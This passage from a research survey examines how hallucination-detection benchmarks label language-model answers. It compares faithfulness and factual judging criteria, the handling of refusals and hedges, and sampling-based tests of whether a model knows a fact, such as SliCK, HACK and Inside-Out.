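This rule flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator accepted, or 94%. It missed only six hallucinated answers, but any rule that flags nearly everything will miss few. Kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053, barely better than chance.

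The method applies the faithfulness criterion literally, so any addition counts against an answer. A one-word reference probably makes this worse, because "Melbourne" is not a statement and, without the question, doesn't entail that the Yarra flows through the city. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395 and improved the balance of errors, but the model still couldn't distinguish a true addition from a false one, since the reference contains neither.

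Entailment models can still be useful for other steps in an evaluation. Semantic entropy, for example, uses them to compare two answers to the same question, which tend to be similar in length and detail.

### Judge models

Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judge models with two main prompts. In the faithfulness prompt, they told the judge to flag any claim that the reference answer contradicted or didn't support, and not to use outside knowledge. In the factual prompt, they explained that a claim can be missing from the reference without contradicting it, and told the judge to flag only contradictions and specific false details.

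The table gives the range of kappa across the three answering models and the error totals for all 900 answers. Each cell shows the value for the faithfulness prompt, then an arrow, then the value for the factual prompt.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021–0.306 → 0.619–0.779 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
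| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693–0.740 → 0.706–0.764 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194–0.530 → 0.626–0.770 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389–0.592 → 0.601–0.686 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378–0.567 → 0.496–0.623 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213–0.376 → 0.428–0.607 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.227–0.370 → 0.218–0.470 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

GPT-5.4 was the worst judge with the faithfulness prompt and among the best with the other. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers, which is why its kappa on Mistral's answers was 0.021. It was following the prompt's instruction to flag unsupported claims, so the low score doesn't show incompetence. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer such claims under the same instructions, so its labels changed little between prompts. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the reason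 for this difference. Readers can't tell which criterion produced the labels if a paper names its judge but doesn't print the prompt.

The factual prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and took the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions. To separate the effect of form from that of the criterion, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual prompt and a long version of the faithfulness prompt, then ran all four with GPT-5-mini. Kappa over all 900 answers was 0.714 for the short factual prompt and 0.739 for the long one, compared with 0.409 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.305 for the long one. Changing the criterion changed about 30% of the labels between the short prompts and 34% between the long ones. Changing only the form changed 4% of the labels under the factual criterion and 10% under the faithfulness criterion. This is good evidence that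 the criterion caused most of the improvement. Another prompt, which added rules for special cases, brought no consistent gain.

The prompt alone does not guarantee a reliable judge. Llama-3-8B could follow the instructions on easy examples but not on real answers. It passed the same six simple test cases as the other judges, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one. But with the factual prompt, it accepted 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, and its kappa fell for two of the three answering models.

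One likely reason is that the factual criterion requires more knowledge. A judge can apply the faithfulness criterion by comparing two texts, but it needs information about Melbourne to decide whether the city was founded in 1935. The human annotators could look this up, whereas the judges relied on what they had learned in training. A small judge may well accept a false date because it never learned the right one, and a judge trained on similar text to the answering model may have learned the same errors.

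Judges also did worse on longer answers. The three best judges, using the factual prompt, disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of the 258 answers, more than a quarter of the total, that hit the length limit and stopped mid-text. The second human annotator's agreement fell less, from a kappa of 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on truncated ones. A judge validated on short answers could therefore be much less reliable on long ones.

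### Removing the additions

If true additions cause the false alarms, cutting them should make the alarms disappear. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. They had GPT-5.6 Sol reduce each answer to its core solely by deleting words. People who couldn't see the labels then checked that the core answer was unchanged, and rejected two. The other 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16.

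GPT-5-mini then marked both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) but 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening changed 45 answers from flagged to accepted, including the Yarra answer, and four from accepted to flagged.

Additions therefore cause much of the problem, but they aren't the only cause, because 28 answers were flagged in both versions. The annotators didn't check whether every addition was gone, so some shortened answers may still have contained unsupported detail.

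Valjakka and colleagues didn't rerun any detectors, so their results show that labels can be badly wrong for their intended purpose, and in which direction, but not that better labels would change the ranking of detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examines how detector scores change with the labels. Valjakka and colleagues also covered only English questions and three answering models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may add fewer false details, or may write more, so the error rates could be higher or lower for them.

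### Answers that are partly right

The answer "Melbourne, founded in 1935" names the right city but gives the wrong founding year. With only two labels, it has to be marked either correct or hallucinated. Under the factual criterion, one false detail makes the whole answer hallucinated, even if the main answer is correct.

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, label such answers separately. Human annotators marked the responses of 17 models to the benchmark's 827 Arabic questions. Besides hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses, they identified partial hallucinations, which answer the main question but add made-up facts. These are a subgroup of the non-hallucinated responses, so with only two labels, the Melbourne answer would count as non-hallucinated.

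*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) uses the same questions to test whether probes trained in one language work in another, but it uses GPT-4o to mark new responses. Under its prompt, a partly correct answer with a clear factual error counts as hallucinated. The Melbourne answer would therefore be marked as hallucinated in *CrossHallu* but not in the other paper, even though the two share a question set and two authors. Anyone comparing their hallucination rates would first have to correct for this difference.

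They chose GPT-4o over BLEURT, the learned measure of text similarity used in the method they build on, because BLEURT was trained mostly on English and does poorly on Arabic. Any study that used BLEURT for both languages would label Arabic answers less accurately than English ones, and a probe might appear to transfer badly between the languages only because of those labeling errors.

Alansari and colleagues checked the GPT-4o judge against a human annotator on 180 answers. The annotator saw the question, reference and response, but not GPT-4o's label. The two agreed on 91.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.82, about the same as the agreement between the human annotators in the Valjakka study. However, the sample contained equal numbers of answers that GPT-4o had labeled hallucinated and non-hallucinated, while most models hallucinated on a large majority of the HalluScore questions. The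 accuracy of the labels on the full data could therefore be higher or lower than 91.1%. Unlike the judge, the annotator was told to count anything unsupported by the question or reference as a hallucination, which is close to the faithfulness criterion. The models had been told to answer concisely, so their answers probably contained few additions for the two to disagree about.

### Refusals and hedged errors

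A refusal contains no false claim, but it doesn't answer the question. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 falsely and declines 15. Its error rate is 25% if refusals count as acceptable, 40% if they count as errors and 29% (25 out of 85) if they are left out.

The choice can affect a detector's score even more. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on the 85 answered questions. Semantic entropy is likely to give refusals the lowest possible score, because ten samples that all say "I don't know" have the same meaning. A detector that asks the model whether it can answer should do the opposite and give them high scores. The following table assumes that all 15 refusals score either below or above every other answer:

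| Treatment of refusals | Error rate | AUROC if refusals score lowest | AUROC if refusals score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 25% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Errors | 40% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Left out | 29% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two detectors separate false answers from correct ones equally well, but either can look far better than the other depending on the rule for marking answers, which papers often describe in one line.

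Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as non-hallucinated. CrossHallu instructs its judge to always mark replies such as "I don't know" and "it depends" as correct, on the grounds that a model that declines to guess isn't fabricating anything. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which trains detectors on some models and tests them on others, also counts explicit refusals as truthful. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* applies the opposite rule to refusals.

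Counting refusals as acceptable suits a detector of fabricated answers, but it is misleading when the same labels are used to compare models. A model that replied "it depends" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero under the CrossHallu rules. Readers also need the share of questions refused, and preferably the share answered correctly.

Hedged errors are harder. Take the answer "Possibly Sydney, but I am not sure" to the Yarra question:

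- In the factual prompt of Valjakka and colleagues, the judge first checks whether the core answer conflicts with the reference, and only then whether it is a refusal. "Sydney" conflicts with "Melbourne", so the answer is hallucinated.
- The CrossHallu prompt lists "I am not sure" among the replies that are always correct, but it also tells the judge to mark factually wrong answers as hallucinated. It doesn't say which rule takes priority, so the label depends on how GPT-4o interprets the prompt.
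- Deng and colleagues distinguish answers that explicitly abstain from answers that commit to something other than the reference. This one does a little of both.
- Cheang and colleagues tell their judge to ignore hedges, so the answer is simply false.

Marking a hedged error as simply false ignores the hedge. If hedged errors count as correct instead, a detector gets no credit for flagging them, even though the answers are wrong.

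CHORD also has a smaller version of the disagreement between the two criteria. Deng and colleagues label an answer hallucinated if it commits to something that doesn't match the reference in meaning. But they define the detector's task as accepting any answer that doesn't contradict the truth. "A city in Victoria" doesn't contradict "Melbourne", but it doesn't mean the same thing, so a detector that accepted it would do the task as defined and could still lose points in the evaluation.

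### Long answers

A single label for a whole answer becomes less informative as the answer gets longer. Both criteria label a biography with twenty correct facts and one wrong date as hallucinated, the same label they give to one that is entirely invented.

One solution is to split the text into separate claims. For their test on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 break each text into individual factual claims, which they then marked true or false by hand. This shows where the errors are, but it takes a lot of manual work. Valjakka and colleagues note that it also doesn't settle which criterion to apply, because someone still has to decide how to mark a claim that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

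In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues mark entities, such as people's names, dates and citations, instead of claims. A language model with web search checks the entities in a response and marks the fabricated ones. In the invented sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland in 1961 and studied at Reed College", the entities to check are "Portland", "1961" and "Reed College", and each could get a different label.

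Entities have an advantage over claims because each one corresponds to particular tokens in the text. The words of a claim such as "Johnston was born in 1961" come from across the sentence, whereas the date is in one place. Researchers can therefore train a probe on the activations at those tokens, and the probe can score each new token while the model is still writing. Web search also removes the need for a reference answer, which an open request such as "write a biography" doesn't have.

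Marking by entity misses some errors. A biography may say that someone resigned when she was dismissed, yet get every name and date right. Search also works less well for obscure subjects. The web may have nothing on where Johnston studied, so a failed search doesn't prove that "Reed College" is wrong. If unconfirmed entities count as fabricated, the labelling becomes more like the faithfulness criterion, with the web in place of the reference answer. Leaving them out removes many of the obscure facts that a model is least likely to know.

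## Deciding whether the model knows the fact

An answer is fabricated only if the model doesn't know the fact, which is harder to establish than whether the answer is false. A dataset can supply "Honolulu" as the reference answer for Obama's birthplace, but it doesn't record whether a particular model has learned it. Questions about invented people avoid this problem because no model can know the answers. For real facts, researchers have to infer what the model knows from its behavior.

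One false answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked the open model Gemma-2-9B for the technical term for a solid with five flat faces, and it correctly answered "pentahedron". When they added a request for correct and factual information before the question, it answered "pentagon". Under a similar request, Mistral-7B changed its answer about the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean, which is correct, to the Pacific. Anyone who saw only the second answers would conclude that the models didn't know these facts.

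One correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows a fact, because it may be a lucky guess. For example, a model asked where an obscure person comes from might guess "Portland" and happen to be right.

### All right or all wrong

One remedy is to ask the model each question several times. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then sampled $k = 5$ answers to each question from each of five chat models. They labeled a question "Known" for a model if all five of its answers were correct, and "Unknown" if all five were incorrect.

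However, Liang and colleagues defined "correct" in an unusual way. They gave each answer a consistency score, based on measures such as its word overlap with the reference answer, and counted answers above the 65th percentile as correct and those below the 35th as incorrect. If the percentiles come from each model's own answers, then 35% of the answers count as incorrect however good the model is. For a model that was right 90% of the time, at least 25% of all answers would be right but counted as incorrect.

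DreamCatcher, the labeling tool from Liang and colleagues, also bases its score on how similar a model's answers are to each other and on the output of a probe. The similarity measure raises the score of a false answer when the model repeats it. They report that the tool matched a human annotator on 81% of 200 entries, but this check tested whether answers were correct, so it doesn't directly validate the Known and Unknown labels.

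Other protocols compare each answer with the reference directly but use different thresholds. In *UniKnow*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers and count a fact as known if at least seven are correct and as unknown if none are. Simhi and colleagues collect six answers, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They count a fact as known if all six match the reference exactly and as unknown if none do.

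### The four SliCK classes

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use a finer scale called SliCK, short for "sampling-based categorization of knowledge". They wanted to know what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it hasn't learned, so they first had to identify those facts. Their model, PaLM 2-S, needed examples in the prompt to show it the expected format because it was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

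For each question, they built ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same type. A question about someone's birthplace came after four other birthplace questions. With each prompt, they generated one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, drawing from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. This gave 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones for every fact, which they sorted as follows:

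| Class | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, but not all | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

Using ten prompts matters because the model's answers depend on which examples each prompt contains. When PaLM 2-S was asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it answered "Punta Gorda" after some sets of examples and "Belmopan", the national capital, after others. That fact is MaybeKnown, but a researcher using a single prompt could have recorded it as fully known or as missed by greedy decoding.

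The share of questions classed as Unknown also varies widely with the type of question. Only 5% of the training questions that asked which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those that asked where someone was born. Some of that difference presumably reflects real knowledge, but a country is also much easier to guess than a city.

Gekhman and colleagues checked the classes by fine-tuning the model on other facts and testing it again. After training on a natural mix of the classes, stopped at its best point, the model answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown. When they used fewer than ten prompts to label the facts, the model answered more of the Unknown questions correctly, so the label had included more facts that the model could produce. They also tried P(True), labeling a fact unknown if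 the model gave the reference answer a low probability of being true. When this method labeled a similar share of facts unknown, the model later got many more of them right. They call that comparison preliminary.

This is good evidence that the classes predict what the model will produce, but weaker evidence about what the model has stored, because the test after fine-tuning also counts only the answers the model produces.

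Exact matching can also mark correct answers as wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 answers that didn't match the reference, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were either more or less specific than the reference. Taking more samples won't help if the model never uses the reference's wording. One of their examples of an Unknown fact is "Where is Benedict located?", with "Hubbard County" as the reference. Several American states have a place called Benedict, and even "Minnesota", the state Hubbard County is in, would have counted as wrong.

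The method requires more than 15 million model runs for the full dataset, but it remains in use. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies the same four classes and measures forgetting by a model's accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out of the fine-tuning data.

### How the number of samples changes the label

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, independently. The chance that all $k$ samples are wrong is

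$$P(\text{all wrong}) = (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the probability of labelling the fact "unknown" is $0.9^5 = 59\%$ with five samples and $0.9^{16} = 19\%$ with 16. The same fact in the same model will therefore probably be labelled "unknown" under the first protocol but not under the second.

| Chance of a correct sample | All wrong, k = 5 | k = 16 | k = 160 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 85% | 37% |
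| 1% | 95% | 85% | 20% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 59% | 19% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 30% | 17% | 0.3% | about 0 | about 0 |

The "known" label changes in the same way. A fact that the model gets right 90% of the time passes an all-correct test 59% of the time with five samples and 19% of the time with 16. More samples therefore make both labels stricter and move more facts into the middle. A looser threshold has the opposite effect. A fact that the model gets right 70% of the time passes an all-correct test with five samples only 17% of the time, but it passes the UniKnow rule, which requires at least seven correct answers out of ten, 65% of the time.

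Temperature can matter as much as $k$. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the last one is right. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the right answer's probability from 10% to 2.4%. The chance that all 16 samples are wrong rises from 19% to 68%.

Taking more samples raises the chance that a model will give the right answer by luck. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and spreads its guesses evenly over 40 American cities, including her birthplace, would have a 12% chance of naming the right city at least once in five samples, but a 98% chance in 160. With 160 samples, SliCK would almost always class her birthplace as WeaklyKnown. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. This seems reasonable when there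 are thousands of plausible answers, but not when there are a few dozen.

### Facts in the middle

Protocols with two labels need a rule for facts that the model gets right only some of the time. Simhi and colleagues drop these facts, which removes only 3.4% to 5.3% of their questions. In SliCK, by contrast, the two intermediate classes contain 40% of the facts.

The models and datasets differ, but the procedure probably explains much of the gap. Six answers to one fixed prompt, five of them sampled at a low temperature, will tend to agree. Ten different prompts give the model many more chances to answer differently. If few facts fall between known and unknown, the test may therefore have varied the prompts or sampling too little to reveal inconsistency.

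Dropping the middle also makes detectors look better. Take the SliCK proportions, and suppose a detector ranks every Unknown fact as riskier than every HighlyKnown one, but can't distinguish Unknown facts from those in the middle. If the evaluation drops the middle, the AUROC is 1.0. If it counts the middle as known, as SliCK does, the known facts are 24 parts HighlyKnown and 40 parts middle, and the AUROC falls to

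$$\frac{24 \times 1.0 + 40 \times 0.5}{64} = 0.69.$$

Leaving out the middle facts also raises the share of unknown facts from 36% to 60%. This helps detectors based on agreement between samples most, because the facts that remain as "known" are those on which the model's samples agreed. In use, a detector will have to handle the middle facts too. Kim and colleagues leave them out of their four test scenarios, but also report results on the full set, so readers can at least see the effect.

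### Right answers the model never gives

All these rules treat a fact the model never produces as one it doesn't know. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested that assumption by scoring candidate answers, including ones the model hadn't given. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

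$$K = \frac{\text{pairs where the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}.$$

$K$ is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as zero. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one and 0 otherwise. Correct answers include different names for the same thing, so a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should rank both "NYC" and "New York City" above "Boston". The full definition averages $K$ over paraphrases of the question, but the study used one wording per question to limit computation.

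A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. If an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

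| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and it didn't produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 samples. But the probe ranks both correct answers above the incorrect ones, so by this definition the model knows the fact perfectly. The definition is generous, though. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six candidates.

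The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at a temperature of 1. A judge model marked the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer if the tested model hadn't produced it. A linear probe trained on separate questions provided the internal score.

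The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score, which was always P(True). A relative gap of that size would take $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

In 9% of questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. The share was still 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Labeling by sampling would mark these facts as unknown at any practical number of samples. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability per sample is probably below 0.3%.

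Some of these cases could be luck. In the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the two correct answers on top once in 15 tries. Longer lists of wrong candidates make this much less likely, and luck can't easily explain a higher average in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The probe also had an advantage because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labeled answers, whereas the external scores needed no training. The finding that the activations contain extra information still holds, but the size of the gap depends on the probe.

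The hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the most common of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. Choosing by probe score reached 32.0% when the reference answer was added to the candidates, but a real user wouldn't have that answer to add. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3% of questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses, since the probe failed to pick them out.

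Labels from internal scoring are therefore useful for checking the results of sampling, but they'd be a poor choice for evaluating other probes on the same activations, because those probes may well make the same mistakes.

### HACK: errors with and without knowledge

HACK uses knowledge labels to sort a model's errors. Simhi and colleagues started with the six-answer test, using three solved examples in the prompt and questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set based on real search queries). Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) got all six answers right for about 66% of TriviaQA questions and 32% of Natural Questions. They got all six wrong for about 30% of TriviaQA questions and 63% of Natural Questions. The paper calls these failures errors without knowledge, written as HK−.

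To find errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer (HK+), the researchers changed the prompts for questions that the model had always answered correctly. Some prompts asked for truthful answers, while others adopted a persona, such as a nervous student. A third kind contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The last kind imitated ordinary requests for help. The researchers counted an error as HK+ if the model's greedy answer was wrong under the changed prompt.

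This happened for 4–6% of the known facts in TriviaQA and 7–14% of those in Natural Questions. The new prompts contained one solved example instead of three, which may have caused some of these errors regardless of the wording.

Simhi and colleagues also tested how stable the knowledge labels were. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, they varied the solved examples, the temperature, the answer length and the number of samples. Pairs of versions agreed on 92–94% of labels on average. Removing the solved examples had the largest effect, reducing agreement to about 80%. The number of samples varied only between five and ten, so this doesn't show that the labels would stay the same with the number of samples SliCK uses.

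HK+ errors varied a great deal between models. The researchers compared sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. The sets of facts that two models knew had a similarity of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. But among facts that both models knew, the similarity between their HK+ errors was only 0.09 to 0.16. (The paper describes the denominator for this as all the facts that both models know. That can't be right for TriviaQA, where HK+ errors make up at most 6.4% of known facts, so it is presumably all the HK+ errors of either model.) A list of known facts that one model gets wrong is therefore of little use for testing another.

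Different prompts also produced different errors in the same model, with overlaps of 0.29 to 0.47. But a probe trained to separate HK+ errors from correct answers under one kind of prompt lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when tested on another. This suggests that the activations are similar for these errors, whichever prompt caused them.

### What the steering check can validate

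Simhi and colleagues could not directly verify the knowledge labels, so they used steering, which changes a model's activations while it generates an answer. They reasoned that steering adds no outside facts, so it should correct errors only when the model already has the right answer.

They recorded activations at the last token of each answer, averaged them separately for correct and false answers, and took the difference between the averages. They then added five times this difference to the activations of the 48 attention heads (small components within the model's layers) whose activations best separated correct answers from false ones.

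| Dataset | HK+ errors corrected | HK− errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13–21% | 5–7% |
| Natural Questions | 7–23% | 2–7% |

The paper summarizes the improvement as up to 22% for HK+ and under 8% for HK−. Steering corrected more HK+ errors than HK− errors for every model and kind of prompt, although the gap was sometimes small. For Gemma with the Alice and Bob prompt on Natural Questions, the figures were 7.3% for HK+ and 4.9% for HK−.

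This supports the claim that the two groups differ on average. We learn little from it about the HK+ label on its own, because the model had already answered correctly six times out of six. It also doesn't show that the model lacks the HK− facts. Steering failed on more than three quarters of HK+ errors, where the model had shown that it knew the answer, so failure on an HK− error can't be strong evidence of ignorance. Steering might also fail on the hidden facts in *Inside-Out*.

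The HK− errors that steering corrected are also ambiguous. Some may involve facts that the model knows but the six-answer test missed, since a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each try gives six wrong answers in a row 53% of the time. In other cases, the steered model may have made a new guess that happened to be right.

Simhi and colleagues calculated a separate steering direction for each group, which adds a further complication. For HK+, both the correct and the false answers concern facts the model knows, so the difference between them should mostly reflect whether the answer is right. For HK−, the false answers concern unknown facts and the correct ones concern known facts, so the difference may mostly reflect how familiar the question is. A direction that makes a question look familiar wouldn't necessarily lead to the right answer. Steering both groups in the same direction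 would show how much of the gap between them comes from using different directions.

### Knowledge and certainty

HACK combines the knowledge label with a second one for certainty, which gives four kinds of false answer:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the fact** | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| **The model doesn't know the fact** | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

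If a model usually answers "Honolulu" for Obama but gives "Chicago" with high probability, the error is certainty misalignment. Answering "Portland" for Johnston with a probability of 0.08 is informed hedging, even though the text of the answer contains no hedge. Fabricated answers are in the bottom row, but uncertainty-based detectors flag answers in the right-hand column. They will therefore miss uninformed guesses and flag hesitant answers even when the model knows the fact.

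Liang and colleagues earlier drew a similar grid, but with honesty as the second axis. In their grid, a model that lacks a fact can either answer "I don't know" or hallucinate. HACK's grid covers only false answers, so it excludes "I don't know".

Simhi and colleagues focus on certainty misalignment (CM). They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that minimized the total number of certain errors and uncertain correct answers, using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. This was stricter than keeping the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, because those proportions produced lower cut-offs and more CM cases.

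The main result is that CM occurs in 9–43% of HK+ errors, which are only some of the false answers. On Natural Questions, Mistral knew about 31% of the facts, and about 9% of those became HK+ errors under the realistic prompts. Measured by token probability, 39.6% of its HK+ errors were certain. Together, these figures imply that certain HK+ errors occurred on roughly 1% of all questions. The estimate is rough because the experiments used slightly different prompts and rules for excluding answers. Errors from apparent ignorance were far more common in this data, since the same model failed all six attempts on 64% of the questions.

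The 9–43% range can also be interpreted as a miss rate, the share of HK+ errors that fell on the wrong side of each certainty measure's chosen cut-off. Some errors will fall there unless the measure separates errors from correct answers perfectly.

Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether CM cases were just noise by checking whether different prompts produced them on the same questions. On Natural Questions, the CM cases from two prompts overlapped by 13–41% on average, compared with 4–14% for random sets of HK+ errors of the same size. So certain questions repeatedly lead to confident errors. This doesn't establish that CM has a cause of its own, because some wrong answers may simply be strongly associated with the question under any prompt.

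The test for CM comes from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), which used the same three certainty measures and called these errors CHOKE. It used two prompts, one written like a child's request for help with a school project and the other about Alice and Bob, and found that 10–40% of HK+ errors were above the certainty cut-off. HACK includes both prompts in its larger set, so the two papers' results aren't independent. Both papers found that models tuned to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's HK+ errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Errors from Gemma-2-27B were about as confident as those from the 9-billion-parameter version.

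HACK also introduces the CM-Score, which measures how many of these errors a mitigation method deals with:

$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{\text{CM errors the method catches or corrects}}{\text{all CM errors}}.$$

The strict version includes only errors that all three measures rate as certain, while the flexible version includes any error that at least one measure rates as certain. Averaged over six models, prompts that ask the model to reconsider its answer scored lowest. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did better, and a probe did better still. A probe that the researchers trained with extra CM examples scored highest, beating existing methods by 1–5%.

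A method that rejected every answer would have a perfect CM-Score, so the score is only meaningful alongside accuracy on correct answers, which Simhi and colleagues also report. The comparison also puts methods that use certainty, but not the probe, at a disadvantage, because the test errors were selected for the model's certainty and such methods miss most of those by design. The probe's higher CM-Score is a reason to use it together with a certainty measure, but it doesn't show that the probe is better at detecting false answers in general.

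## Questions about invented or unknowable things

Working out whether a model knows a real fact takes many samples and still leaves doubt. As a shortcut, researchers often ask about something no model could have learned, such as an invented person, treaty or scientific term, a private matter ("what's in the next room?"), or an event after the model's training ended.

Evaluators don't need a reference answer when a question is about something invented. Suppose we make up a botanist called Odrun Velmarsh and ask a model where she was born. If it names Ghent or any other city, the answer is fabricated, because the model has no information about her. The evaluator only has to decide whether the reply makes a specific claim.

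### Checks the shortcut still needs

An invented name may be real. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of which entities models treat as real, the researchers searched the web for each made-up name and found no matches. This check is sensible because the test depends on whether the name appeared in the training text. It works less well for names made of common parts, which probably belong to somebody.

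The existence of a software package can be checked more firmly because registries list them all. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of coding requests that can't be met as written, includes requests for packages that don't exist and records which registry lacks each one. A response that imports such a package is wrong, at least until someone registers the name.

The choice of names can also bias the test. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* dropped every entity that the tested model misjudged. Llama-3.3-70B misjudged five of 156 candidates, and four of those were made-up names. Dropping them may suit a study of beliefs, but in a test of detectors it would remove the made-up names that the model is most likely to describe with confidence.

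Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, derived more than 60,000 non-existent terms from real concepts and tested 21 models, finding average hallucination rates of up to 86.7%. A model might take such a term for a misspelling and accurately describe the original concept, so researchers need a rule for scoring these replies before they count them as fabricated.

A model can't correctly guess the birthplace of Velmarsh, who is invented, but questions about private and future facts have true answers that it could guess. A model that predicts rain for next Thursday will sometimes be right, so marking it against the weather record would again confuse false answers with unknown facts.

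Whether a model can answer questions about recent events also depends on its training date. *Does It Know?* introduces TYMES, a set of true and falsified facts from news articles, each with a date, so that researchers can select events after a model's cutoff. If the stated cutoff is too early, or later fine-tuning added newer text, the model will know some of the "unknown" facts. Some facts about future events are also public in advance, such as the host city of the next Olympics.

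### Questions that assert something false

The question "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" presupposes that an invented treaty is real. Jung and Gonen found that even frontier models fail to abstain when asked about non-existent concepts, especially when the question presupposes that they exist. A model may answer according to the user's premise even if it has detected that the concept is invented, so a specific answer isn't proof that detection failed.

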